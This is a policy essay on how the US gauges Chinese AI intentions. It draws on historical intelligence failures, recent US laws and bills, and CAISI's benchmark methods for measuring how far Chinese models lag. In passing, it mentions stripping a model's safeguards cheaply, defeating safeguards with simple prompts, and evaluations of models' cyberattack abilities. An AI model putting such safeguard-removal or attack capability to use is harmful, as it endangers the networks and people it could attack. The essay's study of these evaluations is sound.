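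Scholars have not settled whether great powers can discern each other's intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues responded to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). In a 2021 book, Rosato extended his case to supposed examples of trust, arguing that mistrust persisted even between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

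This debate is mostly about what a sensible observer could infer. In *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo studied what observers have actually done. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the views of the Soviet Union held by the Carter administration from 1977 to 1980 and the Reagan administration in its second term. The 2013 article version drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

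Yarhi-Milo found that leaders and their intelligence agencies looked at different things. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid experiences, especially meetings with the other side. They noted a foreign leader's private promises, tone of voice, manner and mood. Neville Chamberlain drew on Hitler's private assurances, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform his view of Soviet intentions. Yarhi-Milo does not judge who read the adversary correctly, but in hindsight Reagan's impressions served him well and Chamberlain's served him badly.

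The agencies, by contrast, counted weapons. American estimates tracked Soviet missiles and inferred Soviet aims from them. The British Chiefs of Staff did the same with German rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. In November 1938, the British military attaché in Berlin had correctly predicted a war in the autumn of 1939. The attaché also reasoned from capabilities, expecting the German army to be at its peak by then.

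Yarhi-Milo noticed a circular argument in American analysts' estimates. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those forces as evidence of Soviet intentions. Analysts of Chinese AI could easily make the same mistake. Someone who assumes that China is racing to AGI might assign unaccounted-for chips to a hidden AGI project, then cite the project as proof of the race.

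Costly signals did not work as reliably as the theory suggests. Carter changed his mind about Moscow after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, continued to see the Soviets as merely opportunistic. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed even Gorbachev's costly concessions. *Price of Peace* (2019) reports a similar pattern in survey experiments: costly signals had the most effect on the people who least needed reassurance, and so drove opinions further apart. If Beijing held back a leading model for safety reasons, hawks in Washington would probably be the least likely to believe that safety was the motive.

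Presidents may also ignore intelligence estimates. Yarhi-Milo found no sign that decision-makers in either American case used the formal estimates to judge Soviet intentions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, recalled deferring to Carter on the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, whom Carter had met and Turner had not. In *Q&A* (Debenedetti 2016), Yarhi-Milo explains that leaders are human and their intuition sometimes outweighs intelligence reports. Trump and Xi met repeatedly in 2026, and Trump's personal impression of Xi may well influence US policy more than anything analysts write about the Politburo.

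### The German bomb

During the Second World War, many scientists working on the Allied atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and many people thought the Germans might have a two-year lead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. HistoryNet reports that Germany had also quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one type of reactor.

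In fact, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the same museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued research but never built an industrial program like the Manhattan Project. According to Physics Today's *The Elusive Truth of Farm Hall*, this was because Nazi officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly.

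General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up the Alsos mission to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, followed the Allied armies across Europe and reached Strasbourg in November 1944. Captured German scientists there refused to talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The mission confirmed this at the end of the war by capturing the laboratories and the scientists.

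This intelligence success shows why capabilities are a good place to start. Once Goudsmit knew that Germany had no industrial program, Hitler's intentions for an atomic bomb hardly mattered. But he learned this about two years after the Germans had made their decision, and only because Allied troops had taken the city where the papers were. The United States cannot count on similar access to a Chinese lab.

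The Manhattan Project went on regardless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had been there to stop Hitler from having the only bomb. Colleagues who stayed told him that they wanted to see whether the theory worked, that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or that leaving would hurt their careers. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves had another purpose from the start, and said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. The historian Wellerstein (2012) warns in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* that the story of Rotblat's departure is more complicated than the usual version. Elsewhere, Wellerstein writes that the project's aim shifted gradually from deterring Germany to striking first as attention turned to Japan.

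Goudsmit's finding was therefore worth a great deal to Rotblat, because his choice depended on it, but very little to Groves, who would have made the same choice without it. Likewise, an American company that cites China to justify its speed could find other reasons to keep going if China turned out to be far behind or willing to stop.

In a history of American atomic intelligence, Houghton describes how the new field of scientific intelligence overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb and then underestimated the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about four years earlier than expected.

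### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that Moscow would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the Soviet achievements themselves caused this "missile gap" scare, though US intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1960 contributed to it.

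New evidence came mainly from Corona, a series of American spy satellites that photographed the Soviet Union. Soviet ICBM launchers at the time were large and should have been easy to see. Military Wiki recounts that in January 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the missile gap, looked through the photographs themselves and found no launchers. Written estimates changed more slowly. Weapons and Warfare reports that papers from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, also described trouble in the missile program, but had no immediate effect on the estimates because they clashed so much with expectations.

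The revision came in September 1961, in a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies. The estimate, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), puts the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States. Air Force intelligence dissented, holding that the Soviets had about 50 in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. Censors blacked out most of the passages on how the agencies knew, but the CIA includes the estimate in its collection of Corona documents.

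Analysts had worked out that deployed missile sites closely resembled installations at the Soviet test ranges, so they knew what to look for. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty. The range of 10 to 25 allowed for sites they might have missed. An analyst could count Chinese data centers in the same way, but would learn less about the chips inside from seeing a roof than about a missile from seeing its launch pad.

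The analysts were much less sure about Soviet plans. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and they forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963. They gave the president no number beyond that date, partly because they had not yet been able to work through what the new evidence implied for the Soviet program. They also thought Soviet leaders might not have decided how many missiles to build, which would make part of the question a mystery.

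The sharply lower estimate of Soviet strength affected American officials' public statements more than their weapons programs. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Gilpatric announced that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. But the buildup continued, partly because analysts expected the Soviets to keep building, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

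### The Soviet biological weapons program

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and took effect in 1975. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Moscow was starting a massive expansion of its own program when it signed. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, one of the program's managers, describes secret stocks of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

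Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, but they had no idea how big it was. *Planning a Plague* reports that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk led to accusations that a weapons plant had caused it, which Moscow dismissed as propaganda. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the program under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some posed as part of the agriculture or health ministry, others as a drug business called Biopreparat. Satellites were far less useful than they had been for missiles, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon.

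The West learned the truth about the Soviet biological weapons program from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in the fall of 1992 (University of Maryland, 2013). The United States and Britain protested to Moscow after Pasechnik's defection. Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the deception and rebuffed the two governments, according to internal documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). The program continued in some form under the Russian government that followed. Western policy changed because officials who had only had suspicions could now make specific accusations, but knowing about the violation was not enough to end it.

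This case is awkward for both sides of the scholarly dispute. Rosato can point out that signing the treaty revealed nothing about Soviet intentions. Glaser and Kydd can reply that the signature was never a costly signal, because the convention has no inspection system and a government that planned to cheat could sign as easily as an honest one. Planning around capabilities, as Mearsheimer advises, would have helped little, because the Soviets had hidden the capability.

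A deal to limit AI training could fail in the same way. Military and civilian developers use similar chips and buildings, and a few hundred people could know about a secret training run without any of them defecting. China's agreement to a deal that let each side check the other's data centers would be much better evidence of seriousness than its signature on a general promise.

### Iraq in 2002

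In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had restarted Iraq's nuclear program and could have a bomb by the end of the decade, that he had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and that he probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the United States invaded in March 2003, investigators from the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no nuclear program later than 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile plants, and no substantial chemical stocks.

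This time the agencies were wrong about a secret, since whether Iraq had the weapons was a matter of fact. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the official inquiry, traces the failure partly to an earlier underestimate. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had thought. They reasonably suspected afterward that Saddam was hiding something again, but over the years that suspicion became a presumption.

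Once analysts had settled on the presumption that Iraq had banned weapons programs, they discounted evidence against it. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed Iraq's statement that they were for rockets as a cover story. Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts believed him because his account matched what they already thought.

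Investigators disagree about how much politics influenced the assessments. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had shaped them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) describes the agencies' change of tone in 2002 as a sign, though not proof, that policymakers' views had begun to influence them. *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* (Kerr 2004) reports the Senate Intelligence Committee's narrower finding that the underlying reporting did not support the estimate's main judgments or supported only weaker ones.

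The correct answer about Iraq's weapons came too late to affect the decision to invade. Better spying before the war might not have supplied it, because only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy his weapons stocks. The commission thinks doubts would have lingered even if the agencies had reached one of those advisers. It blames the agencies more for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had than for lacking it.

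The 2002 estimate was more candid about the uncertainty over Saddam's intentions than about the uncertainty over his weapons programs. The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* quotes a passage in which the agencies admitted to "low confidence" about when he would use weapons of mass destruction. They had expressed moderate confidence that he was rebuilding his nuclear program. An analyst who is sure that China has a hidden AGI project could repeat the error by treating every month without evidence of one as a sign that Beijing keeps secrets well. One safeguard is for the analyst to write down in advance what they would expect to see if there were no such project.

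## Which US agencies are charged with learning about Chinese AI

The US government learns about Chinese AI mainly through the intelligence community and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The intelligence community collects secrets. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates its 18 agencies, which include the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models.

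Some of these agencies' instructions are law and stay in force until they expire or Congress changes them. Others are presidential policy, which a president can drop at any time, and several are only proposed in bills. Nearly all concern what Chinese AI can do, how it threatens the United States, or what China has taken from American companies. The only instruction that explicitly covers how China handles AI safety is in a bill.

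### Presidential policy

President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI directed intelligence officials to review their priorities to better detect foreign spying on the American AI industry. It also made CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, the main government contact for American developers who volunteered their models for testing. Neither task involved finding out how Chinese developers handle risk. It is unclear whether the memorandum still has any force. Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for it, which does not automatically cancel the memorandum, but agencies may no longer be following it.

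The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends that the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office work together to gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. That wording is broad enough to include a Chinese company's safety tests, since a company that skips them could endanger Americans. But the recommendation doesn't mention safety tests, set a deadline or put any of the five bodies in charge.

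The plan specifically asks CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. It also asks CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems and to look for hidden back doors. The censorship tests show how well Chinese companies obey one set of rules, but they are poor evidence about catastrophic risk, because a developer could train a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square without ever checking whether it helps people make pathogens.

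### The $10 million for testing

Congress has funded CAISI, but with looser instructions than some press reports suggest. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) correctly reports that NIST received $10 million for fiscal 2026. It also reports that the money is for evaluating China's frontier models and estimating the gap between Chinese and American progress, but that description matches an earlier stage of the legislation.

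At that earlier stage, the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272*, which accompanied its spending bill in September 2025, recommended up to $10 million for CAISI to measure Chinese models, compare them with American ones, estimate the gap, find vulnerabilities, forecast future Chinese capabilities, and assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models. NIST would have 90 days to report what staff and resources it needed for this work.

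The final spending act became law on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Under its text in the Congressional Record (2026), agencies must allocate the money according to a separate explanatory statement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the relevant lines, which give NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement and let up to $10 million of it go to CAISI for AI "research, standards, and testing." Those lines don't mention China. Agencies usually also follow committee report instructions that the final statement doesn't change, so the House list probably still guides CAISI's work. But CAISI could receive less than $10 million, and it could spend much of that on American models or technical standards.

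Most of the House list is about capability and theft. The search for vulnerabilities comes closest to safety practice, because a tester who defeats a model's safeguards with a few simple prompts learns something about how much care its developer took. The House report asks NIST to develop ways of testing AI for safety and alignment, but in a separate paragraph that is not about China.

CAISI's position is also insecure because no law establishes the center. The Commerce Department created it in 2025 by renaming and redirecting the AI Safety Institute, and could do the same to CAISI. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the center a legal basis. The committee postponed a decision on funding levels, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A draft from the House Science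 Committee (2026) would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

### What Public Law 119-60 requires

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Public Law 119-60), enacted on December 18, 2025, contains most of the binding instructions to the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. It includes the intelligence authorization act for the same fiscal year, and six of its sections relate to learning about Chinese AI.

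| Section | Task | Deadline | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1535 | A Pentagon committee assesses how adversaries may use AI, including any pursuit of AGI | January 31, 2027 | Capability and threat |
| 6601 | The NSA writes guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states | None | Theft |
| 6623 | The DNI writes a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence on emerging technologies | February 16, 2026 | Open |
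| 6706 | The DNI lists Chinese companies and institutions that support the Chinese military | June 16, 2026, then yearly for two years | Threat |
| 6707 | The DNI appoints a manager for all intelligence collection on China | June 16, 2026 | Open |
| 6708 | The agencies produce a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology | December 18, 2026 | Capability, with AI optional |

Officials could use the two "open" sections to cover safety practice, though neither section requires it. Section 6623 requires a plan for sharing intelligence with departments that handle science, public health and export controls. If the CIA learned that a Chinese company had released a model without testing its knowledge of pathogens, the plan could help get that information to health officials. The collection manager could likewise ask spies to find out what Chinese developers' internal tests show.

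The biotechnology estimate is the same type of document as the one that corrected the belief in a missile gap in 1961. Congress could have ordered one on Chinese AI but did not, and the biotechnology estimate will cover AI only if the DNI considers it a related field. The intelligence part of the law also does not require a report on what Politburo members believe about AI risk, though Section 6704 requires a public report on their personal wealth, including assets that other people hold for them.

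The Pentagon committee may produce the most useful public document. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) puts the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the committee and requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of its report. The published part could add evidence to the dispute over whether Beijing is racing to AGI, but it wouldn't show whether Beijing is serious about catastrophic risk.

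The same law restricts the use of Chinese models but makes exceptions for studying them. Section 6604 requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek's application from their national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. Section 1532 bans DeepSeek and other Chinese AI from the Defense Department. The Pentagon can waive that ban case by case for research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Neither ban applies to CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department.

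### The intelligence bills for 2027

The Senate and House intelligence committees have each approved a bill for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The Senate committee approved its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, and the bill went onto the calendar to await a vote of the full Senate. The committee explained the bill in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026), published on August 5.

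The bill has eleven sections on AI. Most concern the agencies' own use of AI or the protection of American developers. One would start a three-year program for the NSA to share threat intelligence with frontier AI companies. Two others would have the intelligence community's research agency study whether its own use of AI could accidentally escalate a crisis, and what might happen when an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones. These are safety questions of a sort, but they concern American systems and what might happen to them.

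The committee wants the DNI to send the president and Congress a written assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses exports of certain AI technology. The report extends this to any agreement on AI with a foreign government. That would presumably include a Trump–Xi deal to limit training, which would then have to wait at least 90 days after the assessment.

That would be a good time to assess whether Beijing intended to comply, but the committee's list of contents doesn't call for it. The list is about proliferation: the other country's export controls, its dealings with countries such as China, and the damage if the technology spread further. The committee asks how the agencies would check compliance, but only in the case of a license. An analyst could still add a chapter on whether China would comply with an AI treaty.

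The same report makes a fuller request about cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. It says the agencies must pay more attention to China's "programs, activities, and intentions" there. It asks the DNI to assess how well they now collect such intelligence, plan how to do better, and estimate the cost for each of the next five years. The unclassified report makes no similar request for Chinese AI, though the classified annex might. The bill would also repeal a program to advance foreign languages critical to intelligence work, which seems a strange way to save money because Chinese regulators and companies publish mostly in Chinese.

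The House committee approved its version on July 20. The bill would help the US learn about China mainly through its provisions on open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the DNI would have to tell Congress how much each agency spends on this work and how many people do it. The bill also calls for an evaluation of how AI could help and for more sharing among agencies. Congress dropped similar reforms from the previous year's final law, so these may not survive either.

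An analyst looking for evidence of Chinese safety practice would start with public material, such as regulations, company papers and job advertisements. The open-source provisions would make that work easier to fund and monitor, but they wouldn't direct anyone to do it. In a summary, the House Intelligence Committee also promises more information-sharing on "AI threats and safety," but it doesn't specify whose safety practices it means.

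The same bill could close off another source of information. It would deny National Intelligence Program money to the national laboratories unless they refuse entry to anyone from China or other countries of concern. The laboratories belong to the Energy Department, which the Action Plan would involve in learning about foreign AI. The ban might stop some theft, but it would also keep Chinese scientists from visiting American colleagues there and talking about their work.

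### A State Department report on China's AI

The House Appropriations Committee has made the clearest request for information about Chinese safety practice. Its draft State Department spending bill, released in April 2026, would require a report on China's AI within 180 days of becoming law. According to The Star, the department would have to identify China's leading AI companies and compare Chinese and American approaches to AI safety, ethics and security risks.

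It would also have to use independent, publicly available benchmarks to track China's progress toward models that can do research and improve themselves without human help. Such benchmarks can show what a released model can do, but they are much less useful for finding out how far a Chinese company has automated its own research, since most of that evidence is inside the company.

The safety comparison might also be uninformative. A department could satisfy the requirement by listing each country's AI rules side by side, but readers would learn little about whether Chinese regulators enforce theirs when enforcement has serious drawbacks. A more useful comparison would identify models that regulators had delayed and tests that developers had failed, and describe what happened next.

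The draft would also support work on "verification approaches for potential international agreements." This work would do more to make mutual restraint practical than anything else in these laws and bills. It could also reduce the need to know Beijing's intentions. In the worked example, restraint scores 0 if Beijing is indifferent. If inspections caught cheating early enough to raise that score above 30, proposing restraint would beat hedging even if the chance that Beijing is serious stayed at 0.4.

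The full House has since passed the bill, H.R. 8595, according to the House Republican Conference. It still needs agreement with the Senate and the president's signature. Even if it became law before the end of 2026, the State Department's report wouldn't be due until mid-2027.

Other members of Congress want a similar report from the Commerce Department. FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025) describes a bill by Delegate James Moylan of Guam that would require an annual assessment of China's AI capabilities to guide export controls. In June 2026, Moylan tried to add such an assessment to another House bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, this time with attention to China's supply chains. This kind of assessment makes sense for an official deciding how strictly to control chips, but an official deciding whether to offer Beijing a deal would need different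 information.

Reports on capability can still change the choice among racing, restraint and hedging, because they affect how much officials value each outcome. If CAISI found that Chinese models were about to overtake American ones, officials might put a higher value on keeping the lead and decide to race, even if they had learned nothing about Beijing's attitude to risk.

### How the sums compare

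The DNI disclosed on April 21, 2026 that the administration had requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2027. The program funds much of the work of the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. CAISI's funding ceiling for 2026 is $10 million, about one eight-thousandth of that request.

This comparison doesn't show how much the government spends on learning about Chinese AI, because the share of the intelligence agencies' budget that goes to AI is secret. If they spent 0.1 percent of their budget request on learning about Chinese AI, that would be $82 million, eight times CAISI's ceiling. They may spend much more. Outsiders also can't tell how much of that spending, if any, goes toward learning about safety practices.

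Congress may also struggle to get a reliable figure for what the country spends on studying Chinese AI. According to the House intelligence bill, agencies leave a "significant" amount of their funding out of the budget justifications they give the committees, Federal News Network reports. The bill adds that only one of the agencies has ever received a clean financial audit, although audited accounts have been required since 2014.

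### The House inquiry into Chinese models

Congress also conducts its own investigations. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened a joint inquiry into Chinese AI models, and they published their report in November. They asked how and why American companies were adopting these models, and what risks followed. They worried that the models would become as hard to remove as Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to replace.

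The committees requested documents and briefings from the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They reviewed the companies' written answers and internal model evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. The rest of their information came from public research, including a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency.

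The report finds that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of this use is hard to trace because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. The committees also conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use, and punishing illicit extraction.

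The committees describe Chinese developers' open-weight releases as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, and state researchers who wrote about binding foreign users to it. This is evidence of a commercial and political intention. A government could want foreign customers and also be willing to hold back a dangerous model, at least until the two aims conflicted.

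The other finding is that Chinese models are becoming more dangerous as they improve, and may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. NIST rated a Z.ai model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. The committees say that anyone can strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This information is useful to American companies choosing a model and officials defending networks. But it doesn't show whether Z.ai had tested for these abilities when it released the weights, what it found, or whether anyone in the company or the government had argued for waiting. The committees could ask Airbnb for its internal evaluations but had no way to make Z.ai hand over its own.

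## How far behind Chinese models are, according to US government tests

CAISI tested Z.ai's models without needing the company's cooperation, because Z.ai had put the weights online. Model capability is therefore one of the best-documented aspects of Chinese AI. Since May 2026, CAISI has estimated how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones.

The size of that lag affects the choice among racing, restraint and hedging. If American companies paused for four months and Chinese ones didn't, the pause would halve an eight-month lead and more than erase a three-month one. With a longer lead, the US risks less by offering restraint if Beijing turns out to be indifferent. Estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from about two months to about a year.

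### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method most fully. CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai's online service. A company can add filters to its service or change the model behind it, so tests of the service might give different results.

CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and reproduced the company's published scores on two tests, one of graduate-level science questions and the other of competition mathematics. This check matters because a bad setup can make a good model look weak. On the other mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had written.

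The main evaluation used both public and private benchmarks. One of the public ones, SWE-Bench Verified, tests whether a model can fix 489 real software problems. Another, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on each of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. CAISI built the private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate the scores. This is much less likely for questions that CAISI has never published.

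CAISI limited how much text each model could read and write during a task, so that no model could score higher just by working longer. It tested the American models through their developers' services, with the outer safeguards switched off for the capability tests. The results therefore compare what the models can do without those safeguards. They don't show how much more help a hacker could get from an American model than from GLM-5.2, because the public versions of the American models have the safeguards on, while anyone can run GLM-5.2 without them.

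### From scores to months

To combine many benchmarks into one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

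$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a one-half chance of solving the task. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, with each subject area counting equally.

The odds of success are the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing. Under this formula, they equal *e* raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by 10. A difference of *D* points therefore multiplies them by:

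$$10^{D/400}$$

A 200-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. This raises a 50 percent chance to about 76 percent, a 10 percent chance to 26 percent, and a 90 percent chance to 97 percent. Some press reports wrongly said that a 200-point lead triples the probability, which is impossible for any task that the weaker model already solves more than a third of the time.

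In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so it put the lag at eight months.

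The lag measures how long ago American companies reached the same level, not how long Chinese companies would need to catch up, since American models keep improving.

Using a single score also means treating ability as one quantity, though V4 Pro was much closer to the leaders in some subjects than in others. It solved 96 percent of the problems on one mathematics test, the same as GPT-5.5, but scored 44 percent on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A test is of little use for comparing models when most of them score above 90 percent.

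### CAISI's results since 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1. CAISI did not yet express the gap in months.

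That December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release in November. CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on V3.1. The model scored 93 percent on a mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 92. On a set of hacking challenges it scored 40 percent, the same as V3.1 and below GPT-5's 74. But on a second hacking test it scored 51 percent, up from V3.1's 37, which looks like more than a modest gain.

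The eight-month estimate for V4 Pro followed in May 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. In an assessment posted on July 17, CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older (NIST 2026).

The gap may have fallen from eight months to six partly because CAISI dropped a test on which Chinese models did badly. In May, a fifth of the overall score came from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. CAISI left that test out in July. GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 Pro at hacking challenges, but outside cyber the two models scored within about two percentage points of each other on every test that CAISI reported for both.

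CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few cyber tests. In one, a model had to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

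Those averages understate how far behind Kimi K3 was. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so reaching step 17 takes less than half the total work. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws.

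The simulated network also had no defenders, so even a complete attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. Small differences in these scores mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21 percent in CAISI's own report a few days earlier.

### GLM-5.3 and the cyber gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai writes on its download page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks and that its cyber ability developed faster than the company had expected.

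The House inquiry highlighted GLM-5.3's cyber ability, citing a CAISI assessment published on September 17, and outside testers confirmed that the model was a big advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found, in an evaluation published on October 30, that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In simulations run by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's best result for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

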